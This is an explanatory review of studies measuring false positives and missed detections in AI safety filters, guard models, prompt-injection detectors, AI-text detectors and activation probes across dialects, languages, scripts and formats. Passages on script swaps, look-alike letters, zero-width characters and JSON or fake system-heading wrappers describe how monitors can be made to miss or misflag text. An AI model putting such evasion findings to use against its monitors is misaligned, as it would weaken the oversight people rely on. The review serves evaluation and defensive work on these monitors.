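With African American English, NSFW-T's recall and FPR rose by about the same amount. The filter gave higher scores to both harmful and harmless prompts, as if the dialect had raised every score by a similar amount. With Chicano English, the FPR rose by 28 points but recall rose by less than 5, so the filter became much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

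The dialects with the highest FPR also differed between filters. Chicano English had the highest FPR in NSFW-T but a lower one than standard English in LatentGuard, and Jamaican English had the reverse. Each filter probably learned its own set of suspicious features, since a general tendency to treat non-standard English as harmful would not produce this pattern.

OpenAI's service flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in every variety. This is reassuring about false positives, but the service also missed most harmful prompts, and a filter that flags so little will rarely flag harmless prompts in dialect. Kim and colleagues also ran the service on German and Arabic prompts. Its recall fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic, while its FPR stayed below 0.5%.

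Kim and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to the prompt's embedding before the image generator uses it, rather than blocking the prompt. They counted how often this made the image noticeably different from what a harmless prompt had asked for. The rate was 20% in standard English and between 40% and 50% in the dialects, including Indian English, which NSFW-T had treated like standard English. The measure is coarse, since changes in layout or image quality can also count. Still, a user who gets the wrong image and sees no refusal could think the system doesn't understand them.

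### Typing errors as a control

A filter might flag dialect more often because of particular dialect features, or because it reacts badly to any unfamiliar text. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues made misspelt versions of the standard prompts that were as unfamiliar as the dialect versions, at least by one measure. They used CLIP, a model that represents text and images as embeddings, and proceeded as follows for each prompt:

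1. Compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the standard prompt and its dialect version. This is the target.
2. Choose an error rate halfway between zero and one, and apply it to the standard prompt. Each error replaces a letter at random, deletes it or swaps it with its neighbour.
3. Measure how similar the misspelt prompt is to the original. If it is still closer than the dialect version, raise the error rate. If it is further away, lower it.
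4. Repeat, halving the range of possible rates each time, until the similarity is within 0.005 of the target or the tries run out. Keep the best match.
5. Do all this with five different sets of random errors and average the filter's responses.

The matching worked well, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.61 for harmless Chicano English prompts and 0.60 for the misspelt prompts. The next table shows how much each kind of change moved the FPR, in percentage points.

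| Variety | NSFW-T: dialect | NSFW-T: matched typos | LatentGuard: dialect | LatentGuard: matched typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Singapore English | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

Typing errors had almost no effect on NSFW-T's false positives, so random spelling noise can't explain the increases for dialect. Kim and colleagues conclude more broadly that safety filters penalise dialect features rather than unfamiliar text in general. LatentGuard's false positives don't support this, because that filter does seem to react to unfamiliar text in general. Typos alone raised its false positive rate for every variety, in one case to more than double the original 3.8%, and in three of the five varieties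 they raised it more than dialect did.

Even for NSFW-T, the cause may not be dialect features specifically. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions, and no native speakers checked whether they were natural or caricatured. Some rewrites also contain words with no counterpart in the original. In a prompt about a boy on a skateboard, "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff" in African American English, and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. "Sick" means impressive here, but a filter for disturbing images could easily treat it as literal. A Chicano English prompt about a passenger train also gained "and stuff", and its score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. Both prompts are harmless, so these are real false positives, but they may be due to the added slang rather than the grammar of either dialect.

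The typo control also can't rule out that NSFW-T reacts to full sentences, because adding typos to the standard prompts doesn't turn their fragments into full sentences. A standard English version in full sentences would have been a useful extra control.

It is harder to judge whether the rewrites kept their content, because CLIP's embedding evidently responds strongly to form. Its similarity scores are therefore weak evidence of either changed or preserved content. The similarity of 0.61 for harmless Chicano English prompts is only slightly above the 0.56 that Kim and colleagues measured between unrelated standard prompts on the same broad subject, such as two different prompts about food. That could mean the rewrites had drifted a long way from their originals, but the misspelt prompts were just as far from theirs, and a few typos don't change a prompt's subject.

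In a better check, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated each dialect prompt back into standard English. An automatic judge compared the results with the originals and found the same content in 98.5% of all pairs. The rate was lowest for harmless prompts in Chicano English, at 93.2%, though in most of the remaining 6.8% the judge gave different answers when the order of the two texts changed. These results make a wholesale change of meaning unlikely, but the check could miss additions like "and stuff", because the translator may drop them.

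Kim and colleagues also compared images generated from the two versions. For harmless prompts in Chicano English, the images had a similarity of 0.88, versus 0.65 for unrelated prompts. However, both images in a pair started from the same random noise, which would make them more alike regardless of the prompts.

The matching is also limited because NSFW-T is built on a different language model from CLIP, so two texts that are equally far from the original in CLIP's embedding may not be equally unfamiliar to NSFW-T. Kim and colleagues checked the direction of the changes as well as the distance, and found that dialect moved the embedding in a slightly different direction from typos in every comparison.

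The experiment is strong evidence that something in the rewrites other than random misspelling raised NSFW-T's scores enough to matter to users. To find out what, researchers could ask speakers of each dialect to rewrite the prompts, then add the grammar, spelling and slang one at a time.

### Kazakh text and short excerpts

Cutting a text short doesn't add new words, because nothing is rewritten. Ozaman's study of AI-text detectors on Kazakh used this method. The main test had 1,530 human passages from before ChatGPT, most between 120 and 320 words long. For 394 of them, Ozaman also tested the first 50 words alone. Five of the detectors in the table are public and were trained on English. The last two are multilingual language models that Ozaman fine-tuned on Kazakh. All used a threshold of 0.5.

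| Detector | Full passages flagged | 50-word excerpts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 14.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 82.0% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 87.6% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned on Kazakh | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on Kazakh | 9.9% | 21.1% |

The public detectors were useless for Kazakh. HC3 flagged no human passages, but it didn't detect any machine text either. Desklib, which did well on American school essays, flagged 59.3% of all human passages and 79.6% of student essays and reports. The defective passages in Ozaman's human class don't account for these errors. Of the 33 passages that Ozaman had checked and found valid, TMR still flagged 28 and Fakespot flagged nine.

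Shortening the passages made Fakespot flag more than three times as many, while TMR went from flagging most of them to flagging one in seven. The fine-tuned mDeBERTa also flagged more, partly because of the shortcut described earlier, which arose because the machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones.

The same detector may have learned a similar shortcut, treating digits as a sign of human writing. In the test set, 86% of human passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of machine passages. Even after Ozaman set a stricter threshold, the detector flagged 2.4% of the human passages without digits and 0.6% of those with digits. Only 209 human passages had no digits, but the difference suggests a risk for people who write about subjects with few dates and figures.

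In studies of English, the effect of length also differs between detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary human documents. RADAR then flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, while Fast-DetectGPT still flagged 1%. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the human texts its detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, and those it cleared averaged 421. It compared different texts rather than long and short versions of the same text, so the short ones might have differed in other ways too.

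Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why the direction can vary. Many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text. An average over 10 tokens varies much more than an average over 200, just as 10 coin tosses are more likely than 200 to come out 70% heads. If the typical score stays the same as texts get shorter, more human texts will therefore cross a fixed threshold by chance. For a threshold set on texts of n₀ tokens, the FPR at n tokens is

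FPR = 1 − Φ( z × √(n/n₀) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for an intended FPR of 5%. With n₀ = 200 and n = 10, the square root is 0.224, so the threshold is only 0.37 standard deviations above the mean and the FPR should be about 36%.

Janga and Zhan tested this on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. For Binoculars, whose typical score for human text doesn't change with length, a threshold set for a 5% FPR at 200 tokens gave 29.4% at 10 tokens and 16.7% at 50. The formula somewhat overestimates these rates, apparently because scores vary less in short texts than the formula assumes. A normal distribution fitted to the actual scores predicts 29% at 10 tokens.

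For a plain log-likelihood score, the same procedure gave an FPR of only 1.0% at 10 tokens. Human passages had a perplexity of about 32 at 200 tokens and about 240 at 10, probably because a language model has so little context for the first few words. The detector classifies surprising text as human, so this shift made short passages more likely to be classified as human. But even with a threshold set specifically for 10-token texts, the detector caught less than 4% of machine passages.

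Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars was stable at every length they tested, down to 50 words, while Janga and Zhan found a large increase at a similar length. Different texts and thresholds may explain the disagreement. Janga and Zhan set a separate threshold for each length, but the log-likelihood score's FPR still differed by genre. At 50 tokens, it was 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news.

A short text also isn't necessarily terse. The first 50 words of an article are still in complete sentences, whereas clipped notes leave out pronouns, verbs and words like "the". The closest evidence on clipped style comes from the image prompts. Many of the harmless prompts were already in fragments, and NSFW-T's score often rose when GPT-5.4 made them wordier. This hints that fragments weren't what raised this filter's scores. It isn't evidence about filters whose training data had fragments mainly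 in the harmful examples, such as a filter trained on hackers' terse commands.

### Alphabets and invisible characters

Kazakhstan is moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to a Latin one, so Ozaman converted 503 human-written and 398 machine-written Kazakh passages into the 2021 Latin alphabet. The conversion kept every word the same, which is about as close as one can get to changing only the form. However, a program did the conversion, and people who type Kazakh in Latin letters may spell differently.

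Converting the text from Cyrillic to Latin script mostly made detectors miss machine-written passages. With thresholds set on Cyrillic text, 17 of 20 detectors caught at most 0.5% of the Latin machine passages. The other three caught more, but they also flagged between 15% and 85% of the Latin human passages. The fine-tuned mDeBERTa's AUC fell from 0.998 on Cyrillic text to 0.384 on Latin text, where it tended to rate human passages as more machine-like than machine ones. Lowering its threshold to catch more machine passages would also have flagged human ones.

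Mixed alphabets are more common in practice. About 5% of the human passages contained Latin letters that look like Cyrillic ones, such as the Latin "i". The test set had 103 such passages, and the mDeBERTa detector flagged none of them. When Ozaman replaced a tenth of the eligible letters in machine text with Latin look-alikes, the detector's recall fell from 99.0% to 63.3%. Here too, the unfamiliar form made the detector miss machine text but did not make it flag human writing.

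Invisible characters can have the opposite effect. Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page, into human documents. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the unaltered documents, the log-likelihood score flagged 98% of the altered ones, and Binoculars flagged 62%. In a second collection, log-likelihood flagged all 1,440 documents. This is probably because the same character recurs so often that the language model assigns it a high probability, which makes the text look extremely predictable.

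The result also depends on which language model supplies the probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 99.9% of the altered documents with one pair of models and 2% with another model, even though the pair was better at detecting machine text in unaltered documents. So a detector that is accurate on unaltered text may still flag text because of odd formatting.

This test was extreme, with so many insertions that almost no sequence of three characters stayed intact. Text copied from a web page might contain a few invisible characters, which would presumably matter much less. But even ordinary formatting can shift a detector's FPR by tens of points, as the non-breaking spaces did in the Czech children's essays.

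Replacing words with synonyms, by contrast, produced almost no false positives. When Shill and Nandi swapped about a fifth of the words in each document for less predictable synonyms, the detectors that rely on language-model probabilities flagged at most 0.3% of human documents, fewer than before the swaps. A reader would notice these changes far more easily than zero-width characters, so a text's strangeness to a person doesn't reliably predict how a detector will score it.

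### Translated text

*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the earliest evidence on how translation affects false positives. Nine researchers each wrote one document in English and another in a different language, such as Czech, Latvian or Spanish. They translated the non-English documents into English with DeepL or Google Translate, then ran all the documents through 14 detectors. For detectors that gave a percentage, they counted a rating of at least 60% likely to be machine-written as a false accusation.

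The detectors wrongly flagged the English documents in three of 126 tests (2.4%) and the translated ones in 14 of 126 (11.1%). GPTZero produced all three false positives on the English documents and six of the 14 on the translations, while eight of the detectors produced none in either set. The two sets contained different documents, so this wasn't a true paired experiment. The result was a reasonable warning in 2023, but the study is too small and too old to give a false positive rate for any detector now in use.

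Shill and Nandi's newer experiment paired each human document with a version that a program had translated into another language and back. RADAR, with its threshold set to flag 1% of the originals, flagged 37% of the translated versions. In Ozaman's study, the fine-tuned mDeBERTa flagged 7.9% of texts that software had translated from Russian into Kazakh, and 0.8% of ordinary human passages at the same threshold. One version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 0.3% of the translations, so the effect again varies between detectors.

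Some of these flags may not be errors. In a machine-translated text, a person supplied the content but a machine chose the words, so a detector that picks up the machine's wording is in a sense working as intended. Whether the flag is a false positive depends on the rule the detector is used to enforce. A student who writes an essay in Latvian and machine-translates it may not have broken a rule against AI-written essays, but a detector can't distinguish this student's essay from one written entirely by a chatbot. For a monitor that looks for harmful requests, any flag on a harmless request is a false positive, because translation doesn't make the request harmful.

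Translation can also distort estimates of how much AI writing there is. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran Binoculars and GPTZero on new Wikipedia articles, with thresholds that flagged at most 1% of older ones. Binoculars flagged 57 articles by one contributor to the Italian edition, who had noted that they were translations from French. GPTZero flagged none of them. The contributor may or may not have used translation software, so the cause could be machine wording or the style of translated prose.

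Brooks and colleagues also found that the share of United Nations press releases with a GPTZero score of at least 0.5 rose from 1.6% in 2022 to as much as 20% in 2024. They suggest that translation into English may have caused the rise, but it would also have happened if staff had begun writing with chatbots.

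## Tests of ready-made safety filters across languages and formats

Many developers download a guard model or rent a moderation service instead of training their own monitor. Someone else chose the filter's training text and usually its threshold, so the developer may not know how well it works for users who write in another language or paste in oddly formatted text. Several tests from 2026 examined this, mostly using harmless text designed to be difficult to classify, which pushes false positive rates far above those in ordinary traffic. The differences between languages and formats are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

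### Hate speech in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, which together cover eleven languages. The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion.

For each language, the test had about 900 harmless sentences that look like hate speech because they mention identity groups, contain swear words, or quote a hateful remark to condemn it. It also had about 140 hateful sentences without slurs, swear words or explicit insults. A system that reacts to particular words will tend to misclassify both kinds. The test is therefore good at revealing a reliance on vocabulary but is a poor measure of accuracy in normal use.

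The study compared the systems with individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences when the test suites were built. It measured the annotators by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences they recognised and the share of harmless ones they passed, and the systems by AUC, except for the keyword list, which gives no score. Guessing would give 0.5 on either measure, but AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, which favours the systems.

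In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored 6 to 55 points below the native speakers, a larger gap than chance would explain. In English, the native speakers scored 0.99 and PolyGuard, the best system, scored 0.87. The keyword list scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators had labeled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The guard models matched the annotators because the labels are disputed, not because the models are especially good at French. The fourth exception was PolyGuard in Dutch, at 0.85 against 0.90.

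The table shows the error rates of three systems in five of the languages.

| Language | Keyword list: FPR | Keyword list: recall | Qwen3Guard 8B: FPR | Qwen3Guard 8B: recall | PolyGuard: FPR | PolyGuard: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 39.3% | 26.2% | 91.4% | 60.7% | 99.3% |
| Spanish | 36.5% | 37.1% | 30.5% | 90.7% | 63.5% | 95.7% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 15.0% | 31.1% | 81.4% | 63.9% | 97.1% |
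| Arabic | 4.3% | 0.0% | 28.7% | 36.6% | 69.0% | 84.1% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 56.7% | 60.0% |

All three systems produce the fewest false positives in Hindi, yet the two guard models perform worst in that language. The test suite writes Hindi in Latin letters, as many people do online, but the keyword list has its Hindi words in the Devanagari script. The list therefore flags no Hindi sentences, whether harmless or hateful.

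The guard models have a milder form of the same problem. The large Qwen3Guard passes 80% of the harmless Hindi sentences but also 77% of the hateful ones, and its AUC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing. Its FPR is low because the model doesn't recognise the warning signs, as with the unfamiliar spellings discussed earlier, and this failure leaves Hindi speakers less protected from abuse.

The toxicity classifier erred the other way, flagging 58% of the harmless Hindi sentences along with 81% of the hateful ones. The study cites the 81% as evidence that a system can handle Hindi in Latin letters, but the classifier's AUC was only 0.64, so much of that recall came from flagging more of everything. Its scores also shifted between languages. A typical harmless sentence scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, and the same threshold gave an FPR of 42% in French and 58% in Portuguese.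 Separate thresholds for each language could even out those rates, but they would not make the classifier better at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones.

Language had little effect on the guard models' false positives. Each test suite builds its sentences from a limited number of templates, so some gap in false positive rate between the best and worst language would appear by chance. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap expected by chance was 11.6 percentage points, and the observed gap was 11.2. For PolyGuard, the expected gap was 12.6 points and the observed gap was 12.3. The small Qwen3Guard had a larger gap, but only because it flagged so little Hindi.

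The study finds that PolyGuard makes both errors most often in Arabic, but the evidence is good only for missed hate. PolyGuard missed 15.9% of the hateful Arabic sentences and at most 5.7% in any other language except Hindi. Its false positive rate was 69.0% in Arabic and 65.4% in German, a small difference that could be due to chance.

Larger guard models did better, but not in every language. Averaged over the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Switching to the larger model would therefore help Arabic and Hindi users least, even though the small model already serves them worst.

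Some of the guard models' errors may come from a change of task. The models were built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but the study used them to judge free-standing statements for hate. A model with a broad policy might, for example, flag a quoted slur whatever the speaker's purpose. The sentences in different languages also aren't translations of one another, so some languages' test suites may be harder than others.

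The other warning is that two of the study's three authors help run Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and the third advises it. The paper argues that monitors should judge behaviour rather than vocabulary, as some of Tuteliq's systems do. But the test included none of the company's products, and the results for every sentence are public, so others can check them.

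### Ukrainian and mixed speech

In a separate test reported in *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) ran Tuteliq's own service on 2,332 messages about fraud, bullying and four other kinds of harm. ImproveIT Solutions, a company Tuteliq had engaged for the study, paid for it. Tuteliq gave free access and could correct factual errors, but had no say in the conclusions.

Language models wrote all the messages, and about half are harmless. Many of the harmless ones, such as a bank's real warning about fraud or a friendly bet between adults, closely resemble harmful ones. Some messages are in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, and others switch between two languages.

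| Group of messages | FPR | 95% interval for the FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 0.7–2.4% | 88.6% |
| Ukrainian, written in Ukrainian | 4.3% | 2.1–8.7% | 92.6% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 0.8% | 0.1–4.6% | 94.1% |
| Surzhyk | 0.0% | 0.0–7.6% | 97.9% |
| Switching between Ukrainian and Russian | 0.0% | 0.0–8.4% | 95.2% |
| Switching between Ukrainian and English | 2.3% | 0.4–12.1% | 100.0% |
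| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 0.0% | 0.0–8.6% | 97.6% |

The zeros here are stronger evidence than the zero for Hindi because recall stayed high, so the service could evidently interpret the mixed messages and still passed the harmless ones. But each of the three groups with no false positives had only 40 to 50 harmless messages. Pooling Surzhyk with the messages that switch between Ukrainian and Russian gives about 89 harmless messages, which puts the upper limit on the FPR near 4%. That rules out a very large increase in the FPR, but not a rate three times as high as in English.

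The higher rate in original Ukrainian comes from seven false positives, all messages that a language model made by removing only the harmful element, such as a request for money, from a harmful message. The service flagged seven of 36 such messages in original Ukrainian and three of 111 in English. It flagged nothing else in the original Ukrainian set.

Tuzhykov suspects that these messages, rather than the language, caused the false positives, and that seems right. In an early check, an automatic judge found that 38 of 71 such messages written by Gemini, one of the models, still contained the harmful element. Tuzhykov had them rewritten, but some of the Ukrainian ones may have kept a trace of it. If so, the cause is content, and a few of the "false" positives may have been reasonable.

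The result may not extend to real speakers, because a language model's Surzhyk may be tidier or more standard than what people type. The study also had only one human annotator, who checked a random fifth of the Ukrainian and mixed messages, plus any whose label the automatic judge disputed.

The writer's style may have mattered in this test even within one language. The FPR was 0.7% on messages by Claude, 2.3% on those by Gemini and 7.7% on those by Qwen, and recall fell in the same order, from 93.6% to 89.5% to 67.9%. But Qwen wrote only 26 of the control messages, and the two false positives among them are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 24%. The models may also have invented different situations, so style may not explain the whole difference.

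### Real prompts in Polish

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) report the best of these tests for realistic text. They ran several guard models at their default settings on 3,000 prompts chosen at random from people's conversations with language models in Polish. Annotators then checked every flagged prompt against the policy of the model that had flagged it, so a strict policy didn't by itself count as a false positive.

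| Guard model | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (multilingual) | 17.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (multilingual) | 16.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (multilingual) | 9.3% | 13.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard (Polish) | 4.7% | 31.6% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B (Polish) | 0.6% | 77.7% |

The two small multilingual models flagged about one in six harmless prompts. More than 90% of the prompts Llama Guard 3 1B flagged were harmless under its own rules. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would be very frustrating to use.

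Polish may not be the reason, though. Wróbel and colleagues ran no English prompts for comparison, and these models might flag one English prompt in six as well. The eleven-language study, which included the same small Qwen3Guard, offers a partial check. The model flagged 43.5% of that study's harmless Polish sentences and 41.3% of its harmless English ones. Those sentences were much harder to classify than ordinary prompts, but the similar rates suggest that the model flags too much in general.

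Bielik Guard, the researchers' own model, has a low rate partly because its policy covers only five categories, leaving out misinformation, copyright and attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. It is also set to flag crime less readily. When the team corrected an oversensitive threshold for that category, the FPR on the real prompts fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, but recall on a separate set made up almost entirely of prompts about crime fell from 70% to 56%. Nobody knows any model's recall on the 3,000 real prompts, because the annotators didn't read the ones that no model had flagged.

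A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing style. Wróbel and colleagues changed accents, capital letters, spacing and individual characters in their own test set. The changes mainly caused the smaller Bielik model to miss harmful texts. Its recall fell from 81% to 62%, while its FPR, counted separately for each category of harm, only rose from 3.2% to 3.8%. Many people leave out accents when they type quickly, so this kind of variation is common.

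### Security questions and reformatted prompts

Filters for prompt injection, in which someone smuggles instructions into an AI system, showed much larger increases in false positives. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim tested seven of these filters on several kinds of harmless text. The most accurate on ordinary prompts was DeBERTa, a language model they had trained to detect prompt injection. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of real prompts on security topics and 81% of harmless prompts in unusual formats.

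The table compares it with four ready-made filters. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard are meant to detect more than prompt injection. Recall was measured on the ordinary test set. The purpose-written prompts are harmless, but the researchers wrote them to sound like attacks.

| Filter | Recall | Real security prompts: FPR | Purpose-written security prompts: FPR | Reformatted prompts: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
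| Shire and Kim's DeBERTa | about 98% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

Only about 43 points of the rise from 1.2% to 81% come from the change in format. Roughly 37 come from starting with more difficult prompts. Shire and Kim made the reformatted prompts from 333 of the security prompts, both real and purpose-written, and DeBERTa flagged 38% of the full security set before any reformatting. The split is approximate because the paper doesn't give the rate for those 333 prompts on their own.

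The formats also differ in how much they change besides form. DeBERTa flagged 72% of prompts wrapped in JSON (a notation that programs use to exchange data), 80% of those surrounded by unrelated text, and 92% of those under a heading that imitates a system's official instructions. The heading is arguably a change of content, because real attacks also pretend to have authority. JSON comes closest to changing only the form, and even that is associated with an increase of about 34 points in the share flagged.

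Reformatting mattered much less for Llama Guard, whose rate was 18% on the full security set and 22% on the reformatted prompts. ProtectAI's rate rose from 22% to 45%. Sensitivity to odd formats therefore varies between filters. Shire and Kim didn't reformat any ordinary prompts, so it is unclear whether DeBERTa would flag a recipe request in JSON. It might react to the format only when the text already contains suspicious words.

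The 31% for real security prompts has several possible causes. The most obvious is topic, since these prompts discuss subjects such as system instructions and the behaviour of AI models. Phrasing may also contribute. Shire and Kim marked prompts that give the AI a role ("act as a ..."), set up an imaginary situation or tell it to run something. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the marked prompts and 25% of the others. Attackers use such phrasing, but people also often use it for harmless purposes.

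Writing style may also have contributed. Shire and Kim had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every ordinary harmless prompt, both for training and for testing. The real security prompts came from public collections and were not rewritten. DeBERTa may therefore have learned to associate harmlessness with a language model's tidy prose before it was tested on people's own, less tidy writing.

The rates for different collections are consistent with this explanation. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the security prompts from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations that wasn't in the training data. It flagged 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly, both of which had supplied harmless prompts that were rewritten for training. The source still had a small effect after Shire and Kim accounted for phrasing. But the collections differ in topic as well as style, and only 68 of the prompts came from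 Dolly. A direct test would be to rewrite the real security prompts with GPT-4o-mini and compare the scores of the original and rewritten versions.

DeBERTa gave these false positives high scores, so raising the threshold would clear few of them. In one version of the model, 32% of all the security prompts scored at least 0.9, 63% scored at most 0.1, and few scored in between. Even the best threshold that kept the model accurate on the ordinary test set left an average FPR of 23% on the real security prompts.

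### Legal text, warning words and short fragments

If unfamiliar writing generally raised false positive rates, these filters should have had higher rates on every kind of specialist text. Shire and Kim tested four kinds, with 250 harmless texts in each, and published the false positive rates for two of their other filters.

| Kind of text | DistilBERT (a small language model) | Word-based classifier |
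|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Financial | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Computer code | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 25.4% | 25.2% |

All four kinds of text came from sources that the filters had never seen, but only legal text caused many false positives. The legal texts came from a collection about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The word-based classifier treated words such as "disregard", "directives", "guidelines" and "internal" as signs of an attack. These words are probably common in legal prose, so vocabulary is the most likely cause of that classifier's false positives. However, Shire and Kim didn't check which words caused the false positives in the legal texts, and DistilBERT might have reacted to long, formal sentences instead.

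DistilBERT's 25.4% is an average over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the standard deviation between runs was 20 points. Two copies trained on the same data could therefore treat lawyers very differently, so a developer who retrained the filter would have to test it again. DistilBERT had the opposite problem with computer code. It flagged little harmless code but missed more than half of the attacks phrased in programming terms.

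The clearest evidence that vocabulary causes false positives comes from keyword rules for phrases typical of attacks, which Shire and Kim included for comparison. The rules flagged no ordinary harmless prompts, but they flagged 23% of the security prompts. Since nobody had trained the rules on examples, they couldn't have learned to associate a style with attacks. A person who asks why a certain attack phrase is dangerous has to mention the phrase, which is enough to trigger the rules. The rules also caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set.

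Harm filters react to topic and vocabulary in the same way. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested several current guard models on two sets of harmless English prompts that sound harmful. Their company designs chips and trains its own guard models, but the figures for other developers' models are still useful.

| Guard model | OR-Bench, hardest 1,000 prompts: FPR | PHTest: FPR |
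|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 90.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 82.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 72.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 10.6% | 6.8% |

The highest of these rates are about twice the 44% rate for Chicano English in the image-prompt filter, even though the OR-Bench prompts are in standard English. The comparison is loose, because the OR-Bench prompts are the hardest of a much larger set, while the image prompts described ordinary photographs. Still, a standard English prompt on an alarming subject can be more likely to be flagged than a dialect prompt on an ordinary one. Llama Guard 4 had low rates, but it was clearly the least accurate of the four at detecting harm.

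A sensitive topic and a terse style can also combine to cause false positives. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the harmless prompts that its own guard model flagged. The model labelled "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a violation of privacy. The alarming noun makes up most of each prompt, whereas a longer message might have included words that showed nothing was wrong.

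These examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate the false positive rate for terse messages. Both also read like fragments of longer conversations, and even a person couldn't be sure what they mean. The labels in such test sets are sometimes doubtful too. For example, one benchmark that Zaratiana and colleagues used counts a request to find a hit man as safe.

More context doesn't always reduce false positives. Tuteliq's service wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless conversations and 1.0% of harmless single messages, perhaps because a longer text has more places for a suspicious phrase. None of these studies wrote each request as both a clipped note and a full sentence, then ran both versions with and without the earlier turns, which could separate the effect of terseness from that of missing context.

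## Probes and language models that watch AI systems

All the filters tested so far take text as input. An activation probe instead takes the numbers an AI model computes as it processes text. These numbers depend on how the text is written as well as on what it asks for, so a probe can respond to style too.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

For a linear probe, the simple kind described earlier, the score for a text of *n* tokens is

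score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xᵢ) + b

Here xᵢ is the vector of activations for token i, often several thousand numbers long. The term w · xᵢ is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its learned weight, and b is a constant.

A language model has to track a text's language and tone to continue it well, so its activations carry that information. Suppose that rewriting a message in dialect changes its average activations by a vector d. The probe's score then changes by exactly w · d, where w is the vector of the probe's weights. If d is perpendicular to w, the score stays the same, however unfamiliar the dialect is to the model. Otherwise, the score rises or falls, even for a familiar dialect.

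A probe learns its weights from training examples, so it can learn shortcuts just as a text classifier can. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam, using ten or fewer real spam emails and additional ones written by GPT-4o mini. Adding a few machine-written emails raised recall by about 10 points at a 1% FPR, but adding ten or twenty times the number of real ones made the probes worse. They suspect that the probes had begun to learn the style of the machine-written emails. They also found that some of these emails were very similar, so a lack of variety could be the cause instead.

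How a probe combines its token scores affects which writing styles it wrongly flags. In an invented example, a harmless message has ten tokens, nine scoring −1 and one alarming word scoring +4. The average is −0.5, so the message passes at a threshold of 0. A clipped version that keeps the alarming word and three others averages +0.25, so the probe flags it. A probe that uses the highest token score would flag both versions, since each scores +4. Averaging therefore raises the risk of false positives for short messages, which have fewer ordinary words to dilute an alarming one. With the maximum, the risk is greater for long messages because they have more chances to contain an alarming word.

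### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on several kinds of harmless text:

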